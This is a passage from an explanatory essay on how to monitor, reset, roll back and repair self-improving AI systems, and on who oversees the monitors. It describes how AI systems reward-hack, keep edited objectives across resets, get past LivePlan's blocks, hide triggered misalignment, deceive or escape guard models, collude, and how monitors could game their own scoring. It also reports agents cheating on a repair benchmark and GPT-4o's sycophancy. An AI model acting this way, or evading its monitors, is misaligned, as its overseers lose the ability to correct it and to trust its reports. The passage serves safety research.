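| Historical Repository | Stores the AI's past states and actions and what happened around it | No, though its contents grow |
| Tester | Checks how well a Predictor would have foreseen the events in the repository | No |
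| Metaprogram | Runs the searches, installs the winners and divides computing time between them | No |
| Operating Program | Decides what the AI does | Yes |
| Predictor | Estimates which futures a candidate program would lead to | Yes |
| Searcher | Looks for better programs | Yes |

To replace the Operating Program, the Searcher proposes candidates. The Predictor estimates how likely each possible future is if a given candidate runs, and the Goal Evaluator scores those futures. The Metaprogram then installs the candidate with the highest expected score:

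score(P) = Σ Pr(W | P) × G(W)

Here P is the candidate, W is a possible future, and G(W) is the Goal Evaluator's score for W. The Metaprogram improves the AI's tools in a similar way. It evaluates new Predictors by the Tester's results and new Searchers by the quality of the programs they find.

Suppose the prime-number program finds 100 primes an hour, and its Goal Evaluator counts only real primes. One candidate has a faster primality test. The Predictor gives it a 90% chance of finding 120 primes an hour and a 10% chance of crashing, so it scores 0.9 × 120 = 108. Another candidate sets the counter to a million and stops searching, so it scores 0. The Metaprogram installs the faster test.

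Goertzel also makes preserving the architecture part of the goal, so a candidate that would delete the Tester loses points. He conjectures that the system would then keep both its architecture and its goal if the Goal Evaluator works correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware. The post mentions a partly finished proof but doesn't include it, and the 2014 paper calls its argument "informal but careful".

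The first assumption is a large one. If the Goal Evaluator read the counter, GOLEM would install the fraudulent candidate and then protect it. Goertzel expects the hardest problem to be building an evaluator that keeps to the spirit of the original goals as the world changes.

The argument also depends on the Predictor being right about programs unlike any the AI has run before, but the Tester can check it only against the past. If the prime-number program had never handled a number above a million, a Predictor could pass every test and still rate the table of 168 primes as flawless. Preserving the architecture is also only one part of the goal, and Goertzel doesn't specify how much weight it gets. If it counted as much as finding 1,000 primes, and deleting the Tester freed enough computing time to find 2,000 more, the AI would serve its goal better by deleting the Tester.

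Because of this protection, the AI can never improve the four fixed parts, and it misses any improvement whose benefits the Predictor does not predict. Goertzel considers the fixed parts basic enough to leave the AI a lot of freedom.

### On a schedule

Resetting the reward function at fixed intervals requires a protected copy of the function and a clock that the AI cannot alter, but it does not require anyone to notice a fault. Yampolskiy objected that the AI could repeat its edit to the function after every reset, a problem that is hard to solve by resetting more often.

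If the monitor resets the function every 1,000 decisions and the AI needs one decision to repeat its edit, the AI makes 99.9% of its decisions under the edited function. Resetting every ten decisions lowers this only to 90%. Resetting before every decision would keep the AI from ever acting under an edited function, but that would be no different from locking the function.

Whether an AI would edit its objective again after a reset depends on what caused the first edit. A hedonistic agent would do so immediately, because it gains from the edit whatever objective it starts with. A realistic agent that misjudged a change might misjudge it again. But if a memory fault or a single intrusion caused the edit, the reset would repair it permanently. Resets are therefore much more useful against accidents than against causes that persist. While an edit lasts, the AI also has a motive to prevent the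 next reset.

A reset removes good edits along with bad ones, including any authorised revision that the designers forgot to add to the protected copy. It also doesn't undo changes elsewhere in the system. The customer-service agent that learned to grant refunds stored that rule in its memory, so resetting a reward function would not have removed it.

### While the AI is working

Other methods leave the AI as it is and correct what it does. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, built LivePlan for agents that fix bugs in large software projects. The agent is instructed to find the bug, reproduce it, write a patch and validate the patch. Before the agent carries out each step it proposes, LivePlan checks the step for ten kinds of "behavioral drift", including skipping one of these stages, looping, and spending more than seven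 steps in a row on one stage.

LivePlan uses fixed rules, not a language model, to detect faults. When a fault triggers a rule, LivePlan sends the agent a standard message or has a stronger language model suggest the next step. If the fault is serious, as when the agent tries to submit a patch it has not validated, LivePlan also blocks the action.

Liu and colleagues separated detection from advice because a language model that has to do both tends to find problems that don't exist. They tested this by comparing LivePlan with a version that consulted the adviser every five steps whether or not anything was wrong. On the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems, the results were:

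| Agent's model | Solved without help | Solved with advice every five steps | Solved with LivePlan | Earlier successes lost with regular advice | Earlier successes lost with LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% | 16 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% | 11 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% | 17 | 7 |

Unneeded advice led agents to fail at tasks they had managed alone. In nearly all of LivePlan's few losses, the advice was correct but the agent did not carry it out properly. Across these tasks and an easier set, LivePlan added an average of eight cents per task.

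LivePlan restores an agent's behaviour, not its objective. The agents it corrected were still trying to fix the bug, but were going about it the wrong way. An agent that set out to plant a security hole could find the right file, write its patch and validate it in the right order without triggering any rule. LivePlan also blocks at most five steps in a row, so that the agent does not get stuck, and then lets the next one through. That is sensible when the agent's objective is intact, but a corrupted agent would get past the block on its sixth try.

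In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) intervene inside the model instead. They had three language models play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and trickster, and recorded the models' activations. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average activation across these roles to the average when the model responds in its usual helpful manner. In conversations about emotional troubles or AI consciousness, the models moved away from the Assistant end of the axis, and this made harmful responses more likely. For example, one model encouraged a lonely user to withdraw from other people.

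The remedy, activation capping, puts a floor under the model's position on the axis:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the axis (scaled to length 1), *h*·*v* is the position along it, and τ is the floor. Suppose *v* is (1, 0) and τ is 5. Activations of (2, 3) have a position of 2, which is 3 below the floor, so the formula changes them to (5, 3). Activations of (7, 3) are above the floor, so the formula doesn't change them.

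Lu and colleagues applied the cap at every token, in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen3-32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. The cap reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that tell a model to play a character who would help with harmful requests. The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation with the lonely user, the capped model suggested that the user talk to other people.

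A 60% reduction still leaves a lot of harm. Without the cap, these jailbreaks succeeded at least 65% of the time, and cutting 65% by 60% leaves 26%. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the floor based on results from the same kinds of test, which tends to inflate the final figure.

Capping does not change the model's weights, so the old behaviour can return as soon as someone removes the floor. A position near the Assistant end also does not mean that the model has a good objective. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, although the demon gives more harmful answers. A language model could pad its count of primes while keeping a helpful manner.

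The floor also needs recalibrating when conditions change. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the axis in Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. In English, the model's normal state was above the floor that Lu and colleagues' method sets, but in all 30 other languages it was below. The cap would therefore interfere with ordinary answers in those languages, most of all in languages with little text on the web. The direction of the axis also varied by language. On a scale where 1 means the same direction as in English, Spanish scored 0.911 and Swahili 0.378. Yoo and colleagues compared languages, not successive versions of a model, but if changing the language can upset the calibration, a round of self-improvement might too.

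### Rolling back to a saved version

Once a monitor finds a fault in the AI itself, the most direct repair is to restore a version from before the fault. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. An update released on 25 April had made the model flatter users, encourage impulsive actions and feed their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

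Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The user trial was a weak check for sycophancy because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, and people tend to approve of a model that flatters them.

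Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began a rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback needed an intact earlier version and people who knew it was sound. It also removed the update's intended improvements, including better use of memory and more recent data. It could not undo the conversations users had already had, and it did not correct the reward that had contributed to the problem, which OpenAI had to deal with separately before training the next update.

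Restoring an earlier version of the AI can sacrifice little progress if the fault appears late. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that Betley and colleagues produced by training models on insecure code. They compared versions saved during training and found that the misalignment emerged after the model had nearly finished learning the task. Stopping earlier eliminated it and kept 93% of the task performance on average. In a second experiment with medical training, stopping early avoided a spread to untruthful answers in only 67% of cases. These figures also come from a single round of training, and an AI that had improved itself for many rounds since the fault would lose more.

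### Repair by retraining

Retraining tries to remove the fault and keep everything the AI has learned since. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents can do this work. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten faults in small language models:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with jailbreaks
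- obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output (prompt injection)
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for the goal
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. They never saw the test questions and could not train the model on a stronger model's answers. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

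For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five tests, which lowers the score of a method that neglects one of them. For two tests with shares of 80% and 20%, the geometric mean is √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%, and if either share is zero, the mean is zero too.

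According to a summary by Anthropic, where the research took place, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's results on a test the agents did not know about. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. The comparison is uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' best method was also picked from about 150 scored attempts, which favours lucky scores. If all 150 methods really closed 50% of the gap, and chance varied their scores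 with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would average about 58%. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as a reason to divide the work, with agents finding promising methods and people refining them.

A monitor may have to repair an AI more capable than itself, and one of the experiments resembles this. Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat weaker model, worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Sonnet had to treat all ten faults together, since repairing one can make another worse. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The winning method used only about 2,400 training examples.

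The paper first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to faults that researchers already understand well, which fits the study's limitations. The agents can repair only faults that somebody has a test for, so they miss rare or new ones. The methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. In 39 of 1,601 attempts the agents cheated, usually by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

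*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the related worry that automated work on alignment could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. This applies most to tasks where good work is hard to recognise, whereas Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that tests can measure. An agent could use such tests to repair the prime-number program if it accepted composite numbers, because anyone can check the result. It would have much less evidence to guide it if the fault were a misreading of what the designers wanted the primes for.

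Retraining can also make the model less useful. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared several ways of removing harmful behaviour that researchers had trained into models. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, usually restored safety best but made the models less useful. With two of the methods used to train in the harmful behaviour, retraining occasionally left the models less safe than before.

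### Would the repair survive further training?

An AI that keeps improving itself will go on changing after the repair. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that further training tends to return a language model to what it learned first. Developers begin by training a model on an enormous amount of text (pre-training) and later adjust its behaviour with a much smaller set of examples. Ji and colleagues treat the model as a program that compresses text, because a model that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. They then ask what happens to both sets when a little new training disturbs the model. In their theorem, the damage to each is inversely proportional to its size:

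(size of pre-training set) × (damage to it) ≈ (size of alignment set) × (damage to it)

They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the weaker one stretches more. If the pre-training set is 1,000 times as large as the alignment set, the new training harms what the model learned from the alignment set about 1,000 times as much as what it learned from the pre-training set.

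In experiments with several models, Ji and colleagues saw performance fall quickly at first, then much more slowly once a model was close to its pre-trained behaviour. The more thoroughly they had aligned a model, the faster it returned to that behaviour. This reversion was also stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that some training examples trigger reversion much more than others, so a monitor might protect a repair by filtering the AI's training data.

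The theorem describes a simplified model that learns from all the data together, while developers train real models in stages. It also predicts that a model will return to its pre-trained behavior, not to the corruption. If a small amount of training caused the corruption, further training should gradually undo the corruption too.

Later experiments also suggest that such changes are easy to make and to reverse. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained misaligned models further on good examples. In most cases little misalignment remained, even when the good examples were unrelated to the ones that had caused it. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of good examples at first seemed to repair models almost immediately, but the effect depended largely on a difference in answer length in the training data. After removing that difference, the researchers could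 repeatedly misalign and repair the models.

A repair can also look complete when it is not. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code until they misbehaved, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the usual tests. But they gave misaligned answers again when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure code examples.

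Mixing good examples with bad ones from the start had a similar effect. When 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions, but 25% of the time with the Python instruction. Another version was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. It always responded normally to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

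Dubiński and colleagues note that such repairs often reduce bad behaviour even when the cue is present. But a monitor should still test a repaired AI under the conditions in which it went wrong. If the prime-number program used to raise its counter only when nobody was checking the list, the monitor has to see what the program does when there is no sign of a check. Rollback avoids this problem if the saved version is older than the fault, because the bad training never affected its weights.

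None of these experiments tested a repaired AI as it kept improving itself. They show that further training can undo a repair, but not how often self-improvement would do so.

### A fault at version 40, found at version 60

Suppose the prime-number program produces one new version a day. Version 39 finds 100 primes an hour and checks each one against its list to avoid counting any prime twice. Version 40 drops this check to save time. The program judges the change harmless because its search never returns to old numbers. But its utility function now gives points for repeated primes too, and the program uses that function to choose its later changes. At version 60, the monitor finds duplicates in the list.

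The monitor first has to find out when the fault entered. If it has kept every version, it can start by testing one in the middle, version 30. That version counts correctly, so the fault must have come later, and the monitor tries version 45, which counts incorrectly. By halving the range each time, it needs at most six tests to find that the fault entered at version 40. This works only if the fault stayed in the program after it entered, and if the program could not alter its saved versions.

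The monitor then examines the 20 changes that came after version 40:

- 12 speed up the arithmetic and have nothing to do with the fault. Each makes the program 2% faster.
- 5 rely on the code that version 40 introduced and do not work without it.
- 3 send the search back to numbers where it has found primes before. These are the fault's own offspring, since they raised the score only because repeats counted.

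Removing the change made at version 40 and nothing else would therefore fail. Five later changes would break, and three would go on wasting time on old primes. The realistic choices are to return to version 39 or to keep the 12 unrelated changes as well. Suppose that each change the monitor keeps has an independent 1% chance of containing something harmful that it overlooked:

| | Full rollback | Selective repair |
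|---|---|---|
| Later changes kept | 0 | 12 |
| Primes per hour after the repair | 100 | 127 |
| Chance that something harmful remains | None, if version 39 is sound | 11% |

Selective repair produces 27 more primes an hour than full rollback, or about 13,000 over the next 20 days. If an overlooked fault would last those 20 days, selective repair is the better choice unless the fault would do more damage than losing about 114,000 primes (13,000 divided by 0.114). A fault in a program that only lists primes probably wouldn't do that much damage, but full rollback is easier to defend for an AI that could do something irreversible in that time.

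The monitor can carry out the selective repair by starting from version 60 and deleting the changes that look bad, or by starting from version 39 and adding back the changes that look good. Both methods give the same program if the monitor judges every change correctly. But if it runs out of time or can't understand a change, the first method keeps any change it hasn't judged, while the second leaves it out. Starting from version 39 is therefore safer, and it gives the designers a sound program to use in the meantime.

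With a language model the choice is harder, because each round of training adjusts the weights from the previous round, so there is no separate change to delete or add back. The monitor can return to version 39 and repeat the later training without the bad data, which could take almost as much compute as the original 20 rounds. Or it can retrain version 60, which takes less compute but may leave the kind of hidden fault that Dubiński and colleagues found.

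Whichever it chooses, the monitor must also remove the duplicates from the list, which is outside the program, and check any notes or successors that versions 40 to 60 produced. Version 39 classified the faulty change as harmless, and if nothing else is different when it restarts, it may well make the same change the next day. The designers therefore need to add a test for repeated primes before they let it run.

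## Who checks the monitor?

The repair at version 60 worked because the monitor identified the right fault and judged the later changes correctly. But a monitor is also a program, and it can break, fail to understand a version of the AI it watches, make the same mistakes as that AI, or pursue an objective of its own.

### Guards for the guards

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz starts from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to set guards over wives because nobody could trust the guards. If every guard needs another guard, the series never ends, and Hurwicz remarks that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". One guard can watch several others, but the guards may still run out of capacity.

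Yet societies do enforce many of their rules, and Hurwicz offers several explanations:

- Physical devices can replace guards. Some car parks have devices that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit.
- Some people are honest enough to follow the rules and powerful enough to discourage others from breaking them. Hurwicz calls them intervenors.
- Voters can remove officials who tolerate corruption below them, which gives the officials a selfish reason to supervise properly.
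- Guards can watch in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3.

A close software equivalent of the tyre-slashing device is to keep the reference objective and test cases in memory that the monitor can read but not write. Voters are harder to imitate, because they control officials only if the officials want to stay in office, and a monitor has no career to lose. If its designers gave it the goal of staying in service, it would also have a reason to hide its mistakes from them. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the economics and law of delegation to AI, and argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail with agents that act at great speed and make decisions nobody can interpret.

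The circle seems well suited to monitors, but Hurwicz says it works only if being watched makes a guard truthful. He also observes that a normally law-abiding player may gain nothing by following the rules if everyone else breaks them. Three corrupted monitors that approved one another's reports could look just like three honest ones, so somebody outside the circle has to check at least one of them.

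The series of guards can still end, because each guard can have an easier task than the one it checks. The monitor must judge whether a new version of the prime-number program still counts primes. To check the monitor, a second guard could give it 100 changes, ten of which the designers have deliberately broken, and compare its verdicts with an answer key short enough for the designers to check themselves.

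The designers also don't need certainty. If each of three guards misses 10% of the faults that reach it, only 0.1% get past all three, and a fourth would reduce this to 0.01%. This assumes that each guard understands what it is checking and that the guards fail independently, and either assumption can be false.

### A monitor weaker than the AI

A self-improving AI may outgrow its monitor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how much a difference in ability matters by having language models play four games. In each game, a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini", which tries to deceive it or escape. Every model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, on the Elo scale that chess players use:

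P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

G and H are the Guard's and Houdini's ratings. If they are equal, the Guard wins half the time. If Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The effect of greater ability depended on the game:

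| Game | The Guard's task | Who improves with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss who among the six players is secretly eliminating them | Both, but the Guard more |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is defending the right answer | Mainly the Guard |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for a hidden fault in a program | Both, but Houdini more |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping, in a story that a third model narrates | Mainly the Guard |

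Backdoor Code is the game closest to a monitor's work, and in it Houdini gained more from ability than the Guard did. This was mostly because more capable models wrote more backdoors that worked. Working backdoors written by stronger models were no more likely to fool the Guard. The games were also simpler than real oversight. Many of the backdoors would be obvious to a person, and the models deceived the Guard because they were instructed to.

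A weak monitor can oversee a much stronger AI when the AI's answers are easier to check than to find. For example, the program can prove that 41 is prime by supplying the number 6. The monitor divides 6^40 by 41 and gets remainder 1. The prime factors of 40 are 2 and 5, so it also divides 6^20 and 6^8 by 41, using the powers 40/2 and 40/5, and gets remainders 40 and 10. By a known theorem, 41 must be prime because the first remainder is 1 and the other two are not. Every prime has a short proof of this kind, so the monitor could refuse to count any number submitted without one. But no such proof exists for the claim that a new version still does what its designers intended.

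### A chain of monitors

Stuart Armstrong proposed avoiding large differences in ability between each monitor and the AI it checks. *Chaining God* (Armstrong, 2008), a mailing-list summary of the essay that Yampolskiy cites, describes a chain of AIs between humans and a vastly superior AI. People can understand the first, least capable AI well enough to trust it. That AI checks a slightly more capable one, which checks the next, and so on.

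The top AI works out what would follow from a particular moral system, and people decide whether they would accept the result. Armstrong thinks this suits people, who are bad at predicting the consequences of adopting a moral system but good at judging those consequences. In a later seminar abstract, he says the approach reduces the problem of making an AI friendly to the "somewhat easier problem of trust".

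Engels and colleagues calculated when such a chain helps. At each step, a trusted Guard oversees a somewhat stronger Houdini, which becomes the Guard for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. Their formula then gives:

| Guard's advantage over an equally able Houdini | Total gap in general ability | Success in one step | Success with a chain |
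|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 400 points | 50% | 58% with two steps |
| 400 points | 1,200 points | 1% | 19% with six steps |
| None | 400 points | 9% | 6% with two steps |

A chain can therefore greatly improve the odds if the task favours the Guard when both sides are equally able. If it doesn't, each link is more likely to fail than to hold, and adding links lowers the odds.

Engels and colleagues used the ratings from their four games to estimate the success rate for a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps. The rate was 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. It was 51.7% in Debate, but a judge choosing at random would be right half the time. These estimates assume that the trends continue in a straight line and that the steps fail independently. They also rest on models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages matter less than how they vary with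 the task.

Small risks also add up when oversight has to be repeated. If each new generation of an AI has a 1% chance of escaping control permanently, and a new generation arrives every day, the chance of still having control falls to half after 69 days. With one generation a month, that drop takes nearly six years.

Armstrong accepted that a chain would be slow. According to a wiki summary by TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair, *AGI Chaining*, he concedes several costs:

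- Each AI can improve on its predecessor only as far as the predecessor can still understand it.
- If any AI in the chain calls itself untrustworthy, or another source does, people should collect diagnostic information and start again from scratch.
- The chain learns only from present human values, so it would probably not lead to anything near the best possible future.
- The chain may report that it can't go further without giving up its checks. People must then accept that limit or accept an AI they cannot trust.

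Starting again after every alarm could take many attempts. If each link has an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm, a chain of ten links takes 1.7 attempts on average, but a chain of 50 takes 13. Ignoring alarms would be worse, because the chain's most dangerous failure is one that nobody notices, in which case the summary says "we're probably doomed".

Because each AI checks only the next, a chain can also drift, as successive versions of the prime-number program did. People should test the top AI's decisions directly wherever they can, rather than relying only on the AI below to check it. Armstrong's division of labour does this for moral questions, but people would be judging consequences that the top AI itself predicted.

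### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Designers could use several monitors and follow the majority. If three monitors each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

That is 2.8%, much better than a single monitor. Now suppose that half of each monitor's errors come from a fault common to all three. In 5% of cases, the fault misleads them all. In the other 95%, each errs independently about 5.3% of the time, and the majority is wrong in about 0.8% of those cases. The total is:

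0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 0.058

So the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time, about twice as often as with independent errors. Adding more monitors barely helps:

| Monitors | Majority wrong if all errors are independent | Majority wrong if half of each monitor's errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

Requiring only one monitor to object, instead of a majority, would not remove the shared 5% either, because no monitor objects in those cases.

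Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a set of answers from 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another set, from 349 models and with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

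Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as sharing an error, which will happen more often with good models. The 60% figure also describes which wrong answer the models chose, not how often they failed on the same question. How often they fail together matters more for a monitor that can answer only "sound" or "faulty", because each case has just one wrong answer.

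*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that takes both into account. For yes-or-no verdicts, it works much like the kappa for the judges who disagreed about written specifications. Two monitors that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of cases if their errors were independent. With the shared fault in the example above, they agree on 90.5%, which gives a value of about 0.47, where 0 means independent errors.

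Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. They found only a slight increase in similarity on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Early evidence also suggests that using a different architecture may not be enough to make models' mistakes differ.

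Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which had done better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions. A monitor from the same family as the AI it watches might be similarly lenient. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is a correlation and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. Neither their study nor Kim and colleagues' tested monitors on changed objectives.

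Both studies bear on Yampolskiy's hope that an "unaffected mind" could detect wireheading in the others. A mind that gains nothing from the fraud may still have learned from much the same text as the others, and so may not notice that the Fermat test accepts 341 as prime.

The best remedy is to combine different kinds of checks, not just different brands of language model. An exact test for primes, a hash of the scoring code and a person who reads the list are unlikely to share a language model's blind spots. A weaker model can also help. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, the stronger models gained most where the two had made different mistakes. Designers can also plant faults and count how often several monitors miss the same one, because the monitors' separate error rates don't show how often they fail together.

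### What the monitor is rewarded for

Even a capable monitor with independent errors can do harm if its designers reward the wrong thing. Suppose they test the program on 1,000 numbers each day and score the monitor by how many of the program's decisions match the reference objective. The monitor can get a perfect score by blocking every change to a version that already passes. Blocking a faster search doesn't lower its score, because the score doesn't include speed. If the monitor can edit the test, it can also delete any number that the program gets wrong.

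Other obvious rewards have problems of their own:

| What earns the monitor points | How it could earn them without protecting the objective |
|---|---|
| A close match with the reference objective | Block useful changes or remove difficult test cases |
| The number of real faults it reports | Let small faults through, or cause faults, so that it can report them later |
| Few interruptions to the AI's work | Stay silent |
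| High ratings from the designers | Send reports that the designers like to read |

Hurwicz distinguishes the legal game, which contains only the moves the rules allow, from the true game, which contains every move a player could make. Enforcement succeeds when players in the true game find breaking the rules less attractive than following them. Designers who consider only whether the monitor approves or blocks changes are analysing the legal game. They also have to ask what the monitor could gain by editing the test, misreporting its results or influencing the AI.

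One of Hurwicz's examples suggests a better reward. Officials in an agency were taking bribes and passing a share up to their supervisors, until higher officials caught them in a sting operation. Designers can run a similar sting on a monitor by planting faults in the changes it reviews. Suppose they submit 100 changes, ten of them spoiled, and give the monitor 9 points for each spoiled change it blocks and 1 point for each sound change it approves.

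- Blocking everything earns 90 points.
- Approving everything also earns 90.
- Deciding by coin toss earns 90 on average.
- Judging every change correctly earns 180.

The designers fix the number of planted faults in advance, so the monitor gains nothing by causing more. This test works only if the monitor can't recognise the planted faults or alter the answers, and it covers only the kinds of faults the designers thought to plant. The designers should also keep some planted faults out of the AI's training, because training an AI until its monitor stops objecting can teach it to hide faults.

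### A monitor without goals, or monitors that compete

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues hope to avoid bad incentives by building an AI that has no goals in the world. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have one part that forms theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if that chance was below a preset limit.

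If the limit is 1% and the Scientist AI estimates a 3% chance that a new version of the prime-number program will count composite numbers, the guardrail blocks that version. The Scientist AI should have no incentive to get the version accepted or blocked, since its training rewards good explanations and not results.

Predictions can influence the events they describe. If a warning leads the designers to block a change, the predicted harm never happens and the warning looks mistaken. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the Scientist AI predict what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no effect on anything else. They also argue that more computing power would make the Scientist AI safer, because it would bring the system closer to the single best solution to its training.

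The Scientist AI is a research plan, and using it as a monitor would still require someone to define harm. "Counts composite numbers" is easy to define, but "departs from what Ada meant" is as hard to define for a predictor as for any other monitor. A guardrail can veto a bad change but can't repair one already in place, so another system or a person would have to propose the repair.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Eric Drexler proposes dividing large tasks among specialised systems so that people need not rely on any single AI being trustworthy. Some systems compete to propose plans, others compete to find problems in them, and people choose among the plans. Specialised agents then carry out the steps, while separate systems check the work and report to people. For version 40, several models could propose ways to remove the fault, rival models could look for mistakes in the proposals,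 and the designers could pick one.

The usual objection is that the AIs might conspire against people. Drexler replies that designers can make this difficult:

| Conditions that help collusion | Conditions that hinder it |
|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants |
| The plan works even if some refuse to join | The plan fails if anyone refuses |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims |
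| Free communication | Communication through a few controlled channels |
| Repeated decisions that participants can observe | Single decisions that are hard to observe |
| Shared knowledge of these conditions | Little knowledge of them |

He argues that designers have practical reasons to choose the second column anyway. For example, diverse critics improve the quality of answers, and any one of them might expose a deception. If ten critics each had an independent 50% chance of staying quiet about a fault, all ten would stay quiet only about 0.1% of the time.

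This is a good answer to deliberate collusion, but critics can share errors without colluding. Ten critics that had all learned the same mistake about prime numbers would approve the same faulty test without communicating. Critics with different histories would help against both problems, but the studies of correlated errors suggest that designers can't get them just by buying models from different companies.

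Drexler also recommends fixed models that treat each problem separately, without a memory of earlier ones. A fixed monitor can't drift, but a self-improving AI can become too capable for it to check, so the designers have to replace the monitor from time to time and test each replacement.

The two proposals are compatible. A Scientist AI could be one of Drexler's competing critics, and his scheme already includes question-answering systems without goals. Drexler would still treat its answers as possibly deceptive and have other systems check them. Checking them seems safer until someone has shown that such a system can be built and trusted.

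### How OpenAI monitors a long-running model

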